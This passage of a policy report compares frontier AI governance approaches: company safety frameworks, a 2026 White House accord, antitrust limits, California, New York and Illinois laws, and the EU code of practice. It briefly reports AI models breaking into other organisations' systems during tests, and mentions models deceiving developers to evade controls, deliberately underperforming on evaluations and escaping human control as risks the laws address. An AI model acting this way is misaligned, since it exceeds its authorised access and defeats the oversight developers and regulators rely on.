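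| OpenAI | The scope of its tests, the results in each tracked area, its reasons for release and, from the High level up, its safeguards | At major releases | Outside tests where OpenAI thinks a release warrants them |
| Google DeepMind | Little in the framework itself, although the company publishes test results with major models. It aims to tell governments about a serious unmitigated risk | At major releases, in practice | Outside experts where it thinks appropriate |

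Anthropic's promises are the most detailed. It will publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any it has already analysed publicly, which partly addresses the secrecy around internal deployment. It will disclose when it has removed something from a public Risk Report, and at least 200 employees will see the full text. An outside reviewer must assess the full report if it covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge the conclusions. Anthropic will ask that reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic and may publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of all or part of any other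 report, though that review may be private. Anthropic will also commission a yearly third-party check of whether it followed its procedures, but not of whether its models are safe.

Frameworks now overlap with law. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices match California's law and the European code, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. This report later discusses whether companies have kept to these documents and how far they have loosened them.

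### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

Each company writes its own framework, so standards vary by company. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a common one, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had recently admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during supposedly controlled tests.

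Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was the main author of the pledge. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a state dinner for the Chinese president the week before. According to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Zuckerberg sat next to Johnson at the dinner, later discussed principles with Huang, and circulated a draft before the executives met Trump for lunch.

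The text runs to fewer than 400 words. Its premise is that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", in a way that builds trust with customers and the public. Companies that train and deploy frontier models then commit to four layers of controls, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length:

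1. **Internal controls** to monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to make sure models don't hack or access systems "in unintended ways".
2. **An internal team** to make sure the controls work as intended and that someone fixes any problems.
3. **An independent external auditor or evaluator** to assess whether the controls work as intended.
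4. **An independent committee of the board of directors** to receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and to make sure problems get fixed.

Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. The layers resemble large companies' financial controls, where managers run the controls, internal auditors check them, an outside firm audits the accounts and a board committee hears from all of them. This is a reasonable model, but in finance, laws and professional bodies determine what the accounts must contain and who may audit them.

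The signatories were Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI, Zuckerberg for Meta and Huang for Nvidia. The White House's December statement listed the same six companies as news reports in September, but named SpaceX, which xAI had become part of, instead of xAI. More than 30 people attended the lunch, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon, but neither company signed. In December, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) went well beyond the accord and called for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models. Of the seven companies on Sexton's list of frontier developers, Mistral and DeepSeek also did not sign.

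Trump called the accord "morally binding". David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei and Zuckerberg called it a start, and Musk described it as companies "grading each other's homework". The accord carries no penalties, and Eric Barbry, a French lawyer interviewed by AFP, asked who would punish a company that broke it. Barbry added that companies can't simply ignore such codes while calls for regulation are growing. He is probably right, but that means the accord's force comes partly from the prospect of a law.

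The accord originally had no dates. The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, began work in October on a 120-day clock and told developers to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. On 3 December it met the six companies and agreed deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

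| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check compliance |

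The last item is weaker than the others because the companies only "will aim to" hold the meeting, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

By the end of January, outsiders should be able to find out whether each company has hired an auditor, but they may not learn much more. Each company must hire its auditor by a set date, but there is no deadline for finishing the audit. The auditor reports to the board committee, and nobody has promised to publish the results, or even to disclose that an auditor found a serious problem. The signatories didn't define a frontier model, for instance by training compute, or say how independent an auditor must be, whether the auditor may test a version without safeguards, or whether a company must delay a release if its controls fail.

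Even in a full audit under the accord, auditors would assess only whether a company's controls work *as intended*, and each company decides what it intends. For example, if a developer plans to review 1% of its model's actions on company systems, an auditor could truthfully confirm that it does, even if catching a break-in would require reviewing nearly all of them. The regular meetings could fix this by producing a common minimum standard. But the deadline for hiring auditors is in December, a month before the deadline for minimum standards, and those standards are internal to each company.

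### Competition and the common standard

The most serious objection to self-governance is that competition puts cautious developers at a disadvantage. A developer that spends three extra months on safeguards may lose customers, staff and investment to one that doesn't. Anthropic makes the same point about itself. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. It therefore separates what it will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

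Other companies have set similar conditions. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind warned in the February 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Each condition is understandable on its own, but together they mean that one careless developer could give all three companies a reason to relax their safeguards.

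Defenders of self-governance reply that companies can agree on a common standard, so that nobody loses by being careful. Huang said at the White House that developers were "moving together as one". Whether this works depends on what the companies want. Some may be happy to wait three months if they know their rivals are waiting too. Game theorists call this an assurance problem, and credible audits could solve it by showing each company what the others are doing. Other companies may prefer to rush ahead when their rivals are waiting, because that is when they would gain the most. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and solving it would take penalties as well as information. The accord could help with the assurance problem if companies shared their audit results with each other, but it does very little about the prisoner's dilemma.

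Anthropic's promises to delay fit the first case. If the company has, or is about to have, a model past its AI research threshold and clear evidence that no rival is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its rivals at that level have good safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least as good. But it hasn't promised to delay in the situation it is most likely to face, where some rivals are careful and others aren't, or where it can't tell.

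The industry already has a non-profit body for working on common standards, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Its staff and members write technical guidance on evaluations and safety frameworks and fund outside safety research. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats, worrying capabilities and weaknesses in their models. This is useful because a method for getting around one model's safeguards often works on others. Unlike the accord, the Forum includes Microsoft and Amazon. But it can't fine its members or stop a release, and a developer that dislikes its standards can leave or never join.

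### What antitrust law allows

Competitors that agree on standards also risk breaking competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal whatever their benefits. They judge most other agreements, including many on technical standards, by weighing their effects on competition.

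Companies can probably agree that each will hire an auditor without violating antitrust law, because the agreement doesn't limit anyone's output. An agreement not to release a more capable model before June looks much more like a limit on output, and good motives might not make it legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous, cheap work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument and said they should make it to Congress instead.

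Trump's signature probably doesn't change this. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies were not immune from antitrust law just because officials had known of their scheme or tacitly approved it. Only Congress can create an exemption, or authorise officials to grant one.

The legal risk is real. On 18 September 2026, eleven days before the accord, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The claim looks weak on that evidence alone, because plaintiffs have to prove an agreement, and executives may say similar things in public without having made one. Companies are also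 generally allowed to lobby together for a law, even one that would reduce competition. But a company that loses a private antitrust case pays three times the damages, so lawyers may tell companies to avoid even harmless meetings.

Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety. Altman replied, in effect, that companies needn't wait for one. Each may be right about a different kind of talk. Developers can already warn each other about a weakness or compare testing methods with little legal risk, but jointly deciding to delay training or release would be very risky without a waiver.

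Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) disagree with Amodei about the remedy. They opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption is risky because the largest developers could use it to agree on standards that smaller rivals can't afford, or to delay expensive improvements that customers want and call the delay caution. Guidance has worked in a similar area. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission told companies that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust problems.

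Guidance tells companies what the agencies are likely to do, but it doesn't stop private plaintiffs, such as the chatbot subscribers, from suing. It could also do little to reassure companies that want to agree to hold back their models together, since the statute exists to prevent agreements much like that. Those companies would need Congress to pass a law first.

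## The view that the law should require disclosure and then check it

An agreement among rivals to hold back their models would probably need an act of Congress, but a state legislature can take the more modest step of requiring each developer to publish a safety policy, follow it and report serious incidents. California, New York and Illinois have all passed such laws.

### Publish first, write detailed rules later

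Bommasani and colleagues called the approach "trust but verify" in June 2025. Developers know the most about their models, so they design their own tests and safeguards. The law requires them to publish and follow these policies, while officials and outside experts check their claims. Over time, the disclosures should show which tests find real dangers and which safeguards fail. Legislators can then write stricter rules or decide they don't need any. Farella Braun + Martel's *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy* points out that Bommasani and colleagues didn't propose a particular bill, but three months later California's legislature cited their principles in the findings of SB 53.

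The main attraction of this approach is that legislators don't have to know the right answer yet. Ziosi and colleagues, in their November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, see it as a way to ease the evidence dilemma described earlier, because companies produce evidence while legislators are still deciding.

They don't think SB 53 should be the last law on the subject. They want California to strengthen the field of people who can evaluate models, ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. But specialists are scarce. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its authors has joined the California office that receives developers' safety reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

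### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Developers would also have had to build in a way to shut the model down and hire an outside auditor every year. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them and could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones.

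SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It works quite differently from SB 1047, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) fairly calls a stricter version of the same law. SB 53 has no duty of care, shutdown requirement, compulsory audit or bar on release. Like SB 1047, it singles out the largest models, so Newsom's complaint about the earlier bill applies to it too. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and need another law.

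When Newsom signed SB 53, he described it as a blueprint for other states, "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework" (quoted in Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*).

### Whom and what SB 53 covers

A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Planning to use that many is enough, so the duties can begin before training ends. In AGORA's copy, the statute seems to count only computation that the developer itself has used or intends to use. On that reading, a small firm that adapts a downloaded model isn't covered.

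A "large frontier developer" must also have had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Investment doesn't count, so a start-up that had raised $5 billion and sold nothing could train the most capable model in the world without having to publish a safety framework. It would still have to publish basic facts at release, report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but the Act's civil penalties apply only to large developers.

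Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of these things:

- giving expert-level help to make or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
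- carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes lawful activities of the federal government, falls in a company's share price, and information that people can already find in a similar form elsewhere.

Much serious harm is outside this definition. The criminals who attacked the hospital in the earlier example were directing the model, so the attack probably didn't lack meaningful human oversight, and it might well have injured fewer than 50 people. Because the definition requires a "single incident", a thousand unconnected frauds costing $2 million each wouldn't count, even though they would do $2 billion of damage in total. The narrow definition spares companies from reporting every misuse of a chatbot, but it also means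 that SB 53 covers little of the harm people are most likely to experience.

### What developers must publish and report

A large developer's framework must describe how the company approaches ten matters. These include the thresholds at which it would consider a model dangerous, the safeguards it would then apply, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. The law also requires the company to follow the framework it wrote.

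A developer must publish the transparency report described in the first section before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. Lending a model to an assessor or using it inside the company doesn't count as a release, but SB 53 has a separate rule for internal use. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" that it gives the office in writing. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public won't see them, but they regularly give officials information about models that nobody outside the company can use.

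Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also submit reports.

The definition of an incident is even narrower than that of catastrophic risk. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and deaths or injuries from a loss of control or from theft of or tampering with a model's weights. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights and nobody got hurt, the developer would apparently not have to report the theft. The only kind of incident that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that catastrophic risk has materially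 increased. A model that broke into another company's systems during a test, as several did in 2026, might not qualify unless it had also deceived its developer.

SB 53 bans false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. Companies may redact trade secrets and information whose publication would threaten cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or break other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. The Act doesn't assign anyone to check the redactions.

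Employees who think that a company is hiding a danger have some protection. If their job involves the risk of critical incidents, the developer can't punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the Act. If such an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal or other punishment, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But these provisions don't protect anyone who goes to a journalist, and an engineer on another team who notices the same danger must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

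### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature also began with a stricter bill. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* describes the original RAISE bill, which would have stopped a developer from releasing a model it had judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators that they would amend it. She objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)). The amendment, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced the text with one very close to SB 53. The findings in the version that the New York State Senate (2026) published also match those in SB 53, including the mention of AI's promise for forecasting wildfires.

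New York gives developers 72 hours, instead of 15 days, to report an incident. The 72 hours start when a developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe so, whichever comes first, so a company cannot gain time by leaving its investigation open. Developers also need the state's agreement to send their internal-use summaries less often than every three months.

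The larger difference is that New York has created a specialised office within its Department of Financial Services, which large developers must pay for. The office can make rules as well as receive reports. According to PRIA's *Relates to transparency and safety requirements for developers of artificial intelligence models*, it could, for example, require follow-up reports after an incident or make developers submit their safety frameworks. California's agencies mostly have to ask the legislature for changes.

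The office is still new. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported the hire in September, along with Hochul's statement that the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch", much like the shutdown requirement in SB 1047. On 10 November the office opened the portal through which large developers must register by 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that a week later the attorney general, Letitia James, announced a separate unit to enforce the law, which was still hiring.

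A large developer can't operate a frontier model in New York without registering. Registration differs from licensing because the developer has to state on the form who owns the company and whom to contact, but not whether the model is safe.

Illinois went further with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which its Senate passed by 52 votes to 5 and its House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. From 2028, every large developer must hire an independent auditor each year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published, but the developer may insist that the auditor read sensitive material on site and take no notes.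 The auditor's report must explain any material failure to comply and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

The White House accord will put auditors into the largest American developers about a year earlier, but its signatories haven't promised to publish any of the auditors' findings. A company could presumably use the same auditor for both audits.

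| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Ordinary deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
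| Registration | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection in the Act | Yes | No | Yes |
| First official report on incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

All three laws use the same computing and revenue thresholds, the same definition of catastrophic risk and the same 24-hour rule for emergencies.

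### When companies write their own rules

Critics can object, largely correctly, that these laws only make companies keep their own promises. Gluck notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that neither law explicitly requires any specific test. None of the three states sets a level of danger at which a developer must stop, or a minimum standard for safeguards.

Suppose two companies have models that are good at virology. Company A's framework commits it not to release a model that makes novices more than twice as likely to complete a dangerous laboratory procedure as they would be with a search engine. Company B's framework commits it only to "take test results into account". Both companies then find that their models triple the novices' success rate. Company A must hold its model back or change its framework, while Company B can release its model and still comply.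 Holding companies to their own frameworks therefore gives them a reason to promise less.

Changing a framework isn't hard either. Company A could apparently loosen its promise on 1 March, release the model on 2 March and explain the change on 31 March. It would have to summarise its test results at release, so an alert reader might guess that the promise had changed, but nobody would have had a chance to object before the release.

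Still, the law improves on a voluntary promise in some ways. A large developer can't decline to have a framework, leave internal use out of it, or drop a commitment without saying so. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* presents SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into something that outsiders can evaluate and the state can enforce. Company B's vague commitment would also be on its website, where legislators could compare it with Company A's more precise one and decide to require the precise version from everyone.

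The Illinois audit may do more than its supporters expect. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) describes it as a check that companies comply with their own standards, but the auditor must check compliance with a whole section of the Act, including its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor who took that ban seriously would have to check whether the company's account of the risk was true, as well as whether the company had followed its procedures. Otherwise, the audit report could be mostly about paperwork. The Act requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but few standards for frontier AI safety are generally accepted yet.

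Defenders of "trust but verify" can also reply that the approach was meant to gather evidence for better rules, and that company promises were never meant to be the final standard. On this view, vague frameworks are tolerable in the first few years if legislators are learning something. The narrow definition of an incident then looks like a bigger flaw than letting companies write their own frameworks. If almost nothing qualifies as an incident, the states' annual reports will be nearly empty. The reports must also be anonymous, and when only a handful of companies are large enough to be covered, almost any useful detail could identify the one involved. Adding near misses and all thefts of model weights to the definition would probably teach legislators more than adding an eleventh topic to the frameworks.

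### Fifty states and one Congress

Developers also worry about having to follow fifty different laws. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, already see an "emerging patchwork". But Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws are similar enough to amount to a national standard, because developers of the most advanced models will operate in those states anyway. When Pritzker signed the Illinois law, Dougherty (2026) reported legislators' estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market.

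At present the second view seems closer to the truth. One framework and one release report can satisfy all three states, and a company that reports every incident within 72 hours will meet all three ordinary deadlines. A developer would still have to register twice and send quarterly summaries to three agencies, which makes twelve filings a year, largely about the same assessments. This duplication is a nuisance, but hardly a serious burden for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. The states could reduce it further by sharing confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use, as Narayan (2026) suggests in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*.

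The patchwork could get worse, however. The three state laws so far are similar, but later ones may not be. Each state has copied the one before and added something, with New York adding a rule-making office and Illinois adding audits. If New York's office uses its powers freely or another state requires a kill switch, developers will no longer be able to comply with every state's law using one set of documents.

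A federal law could settle the matter by preempting, or overriding, state laws that conflict with it. The president can't do this alone. In an executive order of December 2025, Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, for instance on the ground that they burden trade between states. He also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws the administration considered onerous, and asked for draft legislation to override state laws. But the order does not itself preempt anything, as JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* explains, and any challenge needs further action by an agency or a court.

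In Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. According to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), it would have suspended state laws for three years, but only those about AI development. Those presumably included all three frontier laws. In return, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would have faced audits twice a year, more often than in Illinois. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours and that unions and consumer groups opposed it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) adds that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

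By September, senators were negotiating a draft bill that would also override state AI laws, but would put a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relays a Reuters report. SB 1047 had similar provisions, which SB 53 lacks. So not everyone who wants to override state laws wants less regulation, and a supporter of SB 1047 might gladly trade SB 53 for the Senate's version.

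By early December 2026, Congress had passed neither draft and had several newer frontier AI bills before it. The state laws still stood. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that November's midterms won't end the patchwork of state laws but could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight.

The states have prepared for federal rules. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. Even if Congress doesn't preempt state law, California and New York can let developers meet their incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule that is at least roughly as strict. Illinois offers a similar option for its whole Act, but only if the federal rule includes independent audits.

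People who support these laws mainly for the evidence they produce could accept a federal replacement that collected the same information or more. For them, suspending the state laws without a replacement would be much worse, because a three-year freeze from early 2027 would halt the New York and Illinois laws before either state had published its first report on incidents.

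## The view that a regulator should set and enforce the duties: the European Union

The European Union gives a regulator a much larger role than California does. California's law holds developers to safety frameworks that they write themselves, and no official decides whether a framework is good enough. The EU's AI Act sets the duties, a code of practice details how to meet them, and the AI Office, part of the European Commission, can demand documents, test a model and order a developer to reduce the model's risks. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, even if the company is based elsewhere, so it binds both OpenAI and France's Mistral.

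### The reasons for a regulator

The European Commission's web page *AI Act* gives the general reason for the law, which is that existing legislation offers people some protection but can't deal with the specific problems AI may bring. ASIS International's *EU Commission Releases Security Requirements for Advanced General-Purpose AI Providers* gives two further reasons why the Commission concentrates on the most advanced models. The first is that these models could make it easier to develop chemical or biological weapons, or humans could lose control of them. The second is that many other AI systems in Europe depend on them. If a hospital, a bank and a school all buy products built on the same model, none of them can examine it properly, and it is cheaper for one regulator to check the model than for three customers to try.

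A statute detailed enough to guide the companies would soon be out of date, which is one of the better arguments for self-governance. The EU addressed this by putting the lasting duties in the Act and the details in a code that is easier to revise. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code, with feedback from developers and civil society. The nine responsible for its Safety and Security chapter included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI; Marta Ziosi, who later led the Carnegie report on California's law; and Markus Anderljung, who helped write the proposal for tiered reporting described earlier. Some people therefore favour both disclosure laws and the European approach.

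The nine published a joint statement with the chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces. They call the chapter "the best framework of its kind in the world", though they are not neutral judges. They want the Commission to review it about every two years, with emergency updates only in very rare cases. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, stressed that AI stakeholders had helped to design the code and that it was "aligned with their needs" (quoted in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*). Involving them probably made companies more willing to sign, but it also gave companies a chance to soften the rules.

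### Two levels of duty

The lower level covers every general-purpose model. As a rough guide, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if training it took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. The developer must keep technical documentation up to date for the AI Office and give businesses that build on the model the information they need. The code's Transparency chapter provides a standard form for this (European Commission, 2025). All developers must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of what they trained the model on, as OPI, Greece's copyright organisation, explains. Developers of free and open-source models don't have to produce the documentation unless the model poses systemic risk, but they still need the policy and the summary.

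The higher level covers models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists four more duties for their developers: to evaluate the model, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents, and to protect the model against theft and attack. According to the European Commission, developers must also notify it once they know they are developing such a model. A European regulator should therefore learn of a frontier model while it is still in training.

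The threshold of 10²⁵ operations doesn't fit the Act's definition of systemic risk very well. The Act defines that risk as specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. It suggested that the Commission raise the threshold, add capability tests, or create a fast and reliable process for the exemptions that developers can already request. These suggestions seem sensible, because reading reports about mediocre models leaves officials less time for the dangerous ones.

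### From framework to incident report

The Safety and Security chapter turns the four extra duties into ten commitments. Suppose the developer of the virology model signs it.

The developer begins with a safety framework, as in California, but the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) specifies the contents in more detail. The framework must define measurable levels of risk, specify which safeguards each level requires, and estimate when the developer's models will reach the next level. It must also describe any process by which governments influence the developer's decisions to go ahead. The developer must finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. After release, the developer must check at least once a year whether the framework is still adequate and whether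 it has been followed.

Next, the developer identifies the risks. It can't leave out any of these four:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents
- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

It must also look for other risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights. OpenAI doesn't track manipulation under its Preparedness Framework, but it must assess that risk because it has signed the code.

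For each risk, the developer gathers outside evidence, tests the model, works out how harm could occur, and estimates how likely and how severe it would be. The estimate can be as loose as "moderate", but the code is stricter about the tests. Testers must elicit at least as much capability from the model as a plausible attacker could, and must minimise the chance that the model deliberately underperforms.

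The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable. The code requires it to allow a safety margin for weak testing, later improvements and safeguards that fail. Suppose the developer's framework sets the limit at doubling a novice's chance of completing a dangerous laboratory procedure, and in its tests the model raised that chance by a factor of 1.8. If better prompting could plausibly raise the result by another 20%, the true figure could be 1.8 × 1.2 = 2.16, which is over the limit. The developer would have to add safeguards and reassess the model before releasing it or continuing to develop or use it.

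Company B in the previous section, which promised only to "take test results into account", would breach the code because its promise doesn't set a measurable level of risk. But each company still chooses its own line and the size of its margin. A company that drew the line at a fivefold increase would have to justify that choice to the AI Office but wouldn't need its permission.

Developers must protect the weights against insiders, including AI models themselves, and against outside criminals. The code describes these criminals as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. It doesn't expressly mention foreign intelligence services, which can spend far more. Developers needn't protect a model less capable than one anyone can already download.

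All of this goes into a Model Report for the AI Office, which must also cover the model's training, its uses inside the company (including to build other models), the results of every relevant test, the argument that the risks are acceptable, and the conditions under which that argument would fail. The developer must attach at least five randomly chosen samples of what the model did in each test. If the model scored badly on a hacking test, for example, an official can use the samples to check whether it lacked the skill, refused to try or ran into a software fault.

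The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report and may not receive it until the day of release. If the office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, it can accept an interim version and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. A model could therefore be on sale for three weeks before any official has read the full results. Developers must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months unless little has changed.

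Independent outside evaluators must test the model as well. The code makes exceptions for models that are no riskier than one the developer has already assessed, and for developers that can't find a qualified evaluator. It gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of a sufficient search. Qualified evaluators are scarce, so developers might use the second exception often, but they would then have to allow for the added uncertainty when judging the risk.

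After release, the developer must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These requirements would help address the complaint that companies' terms of service obstruct safety research.

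If something goes wrong, the deadline for the first incident report depends on the harm:

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

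A company has twice as long to report a death as a break-in. Reporting a break-in can be more urgent because it may still be spreading and other organisations may be able to stop it. The deadline runs from when the developer learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved. The developer then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The theft of a model's weights counts as a serious breach even if nobody gets hurt. The attack on the hospital in the earlier example would probably count too, though in California the developer might not have to report it.

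### What the public sees

The AI Office learns far more than anyone else:

| Information | AI Office | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Full text within five business days | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce systemic risks |
| Test results and reasons for release | Everything relevant, in the Model Report | A high-level description, on the same condition |
| Detailed architecture | On request | Nothing required |
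| Incidents | Reports by the deadlines above | Nothing required |
| Training data | A description in the Model Report, and more in the documentation | A summary of the content |

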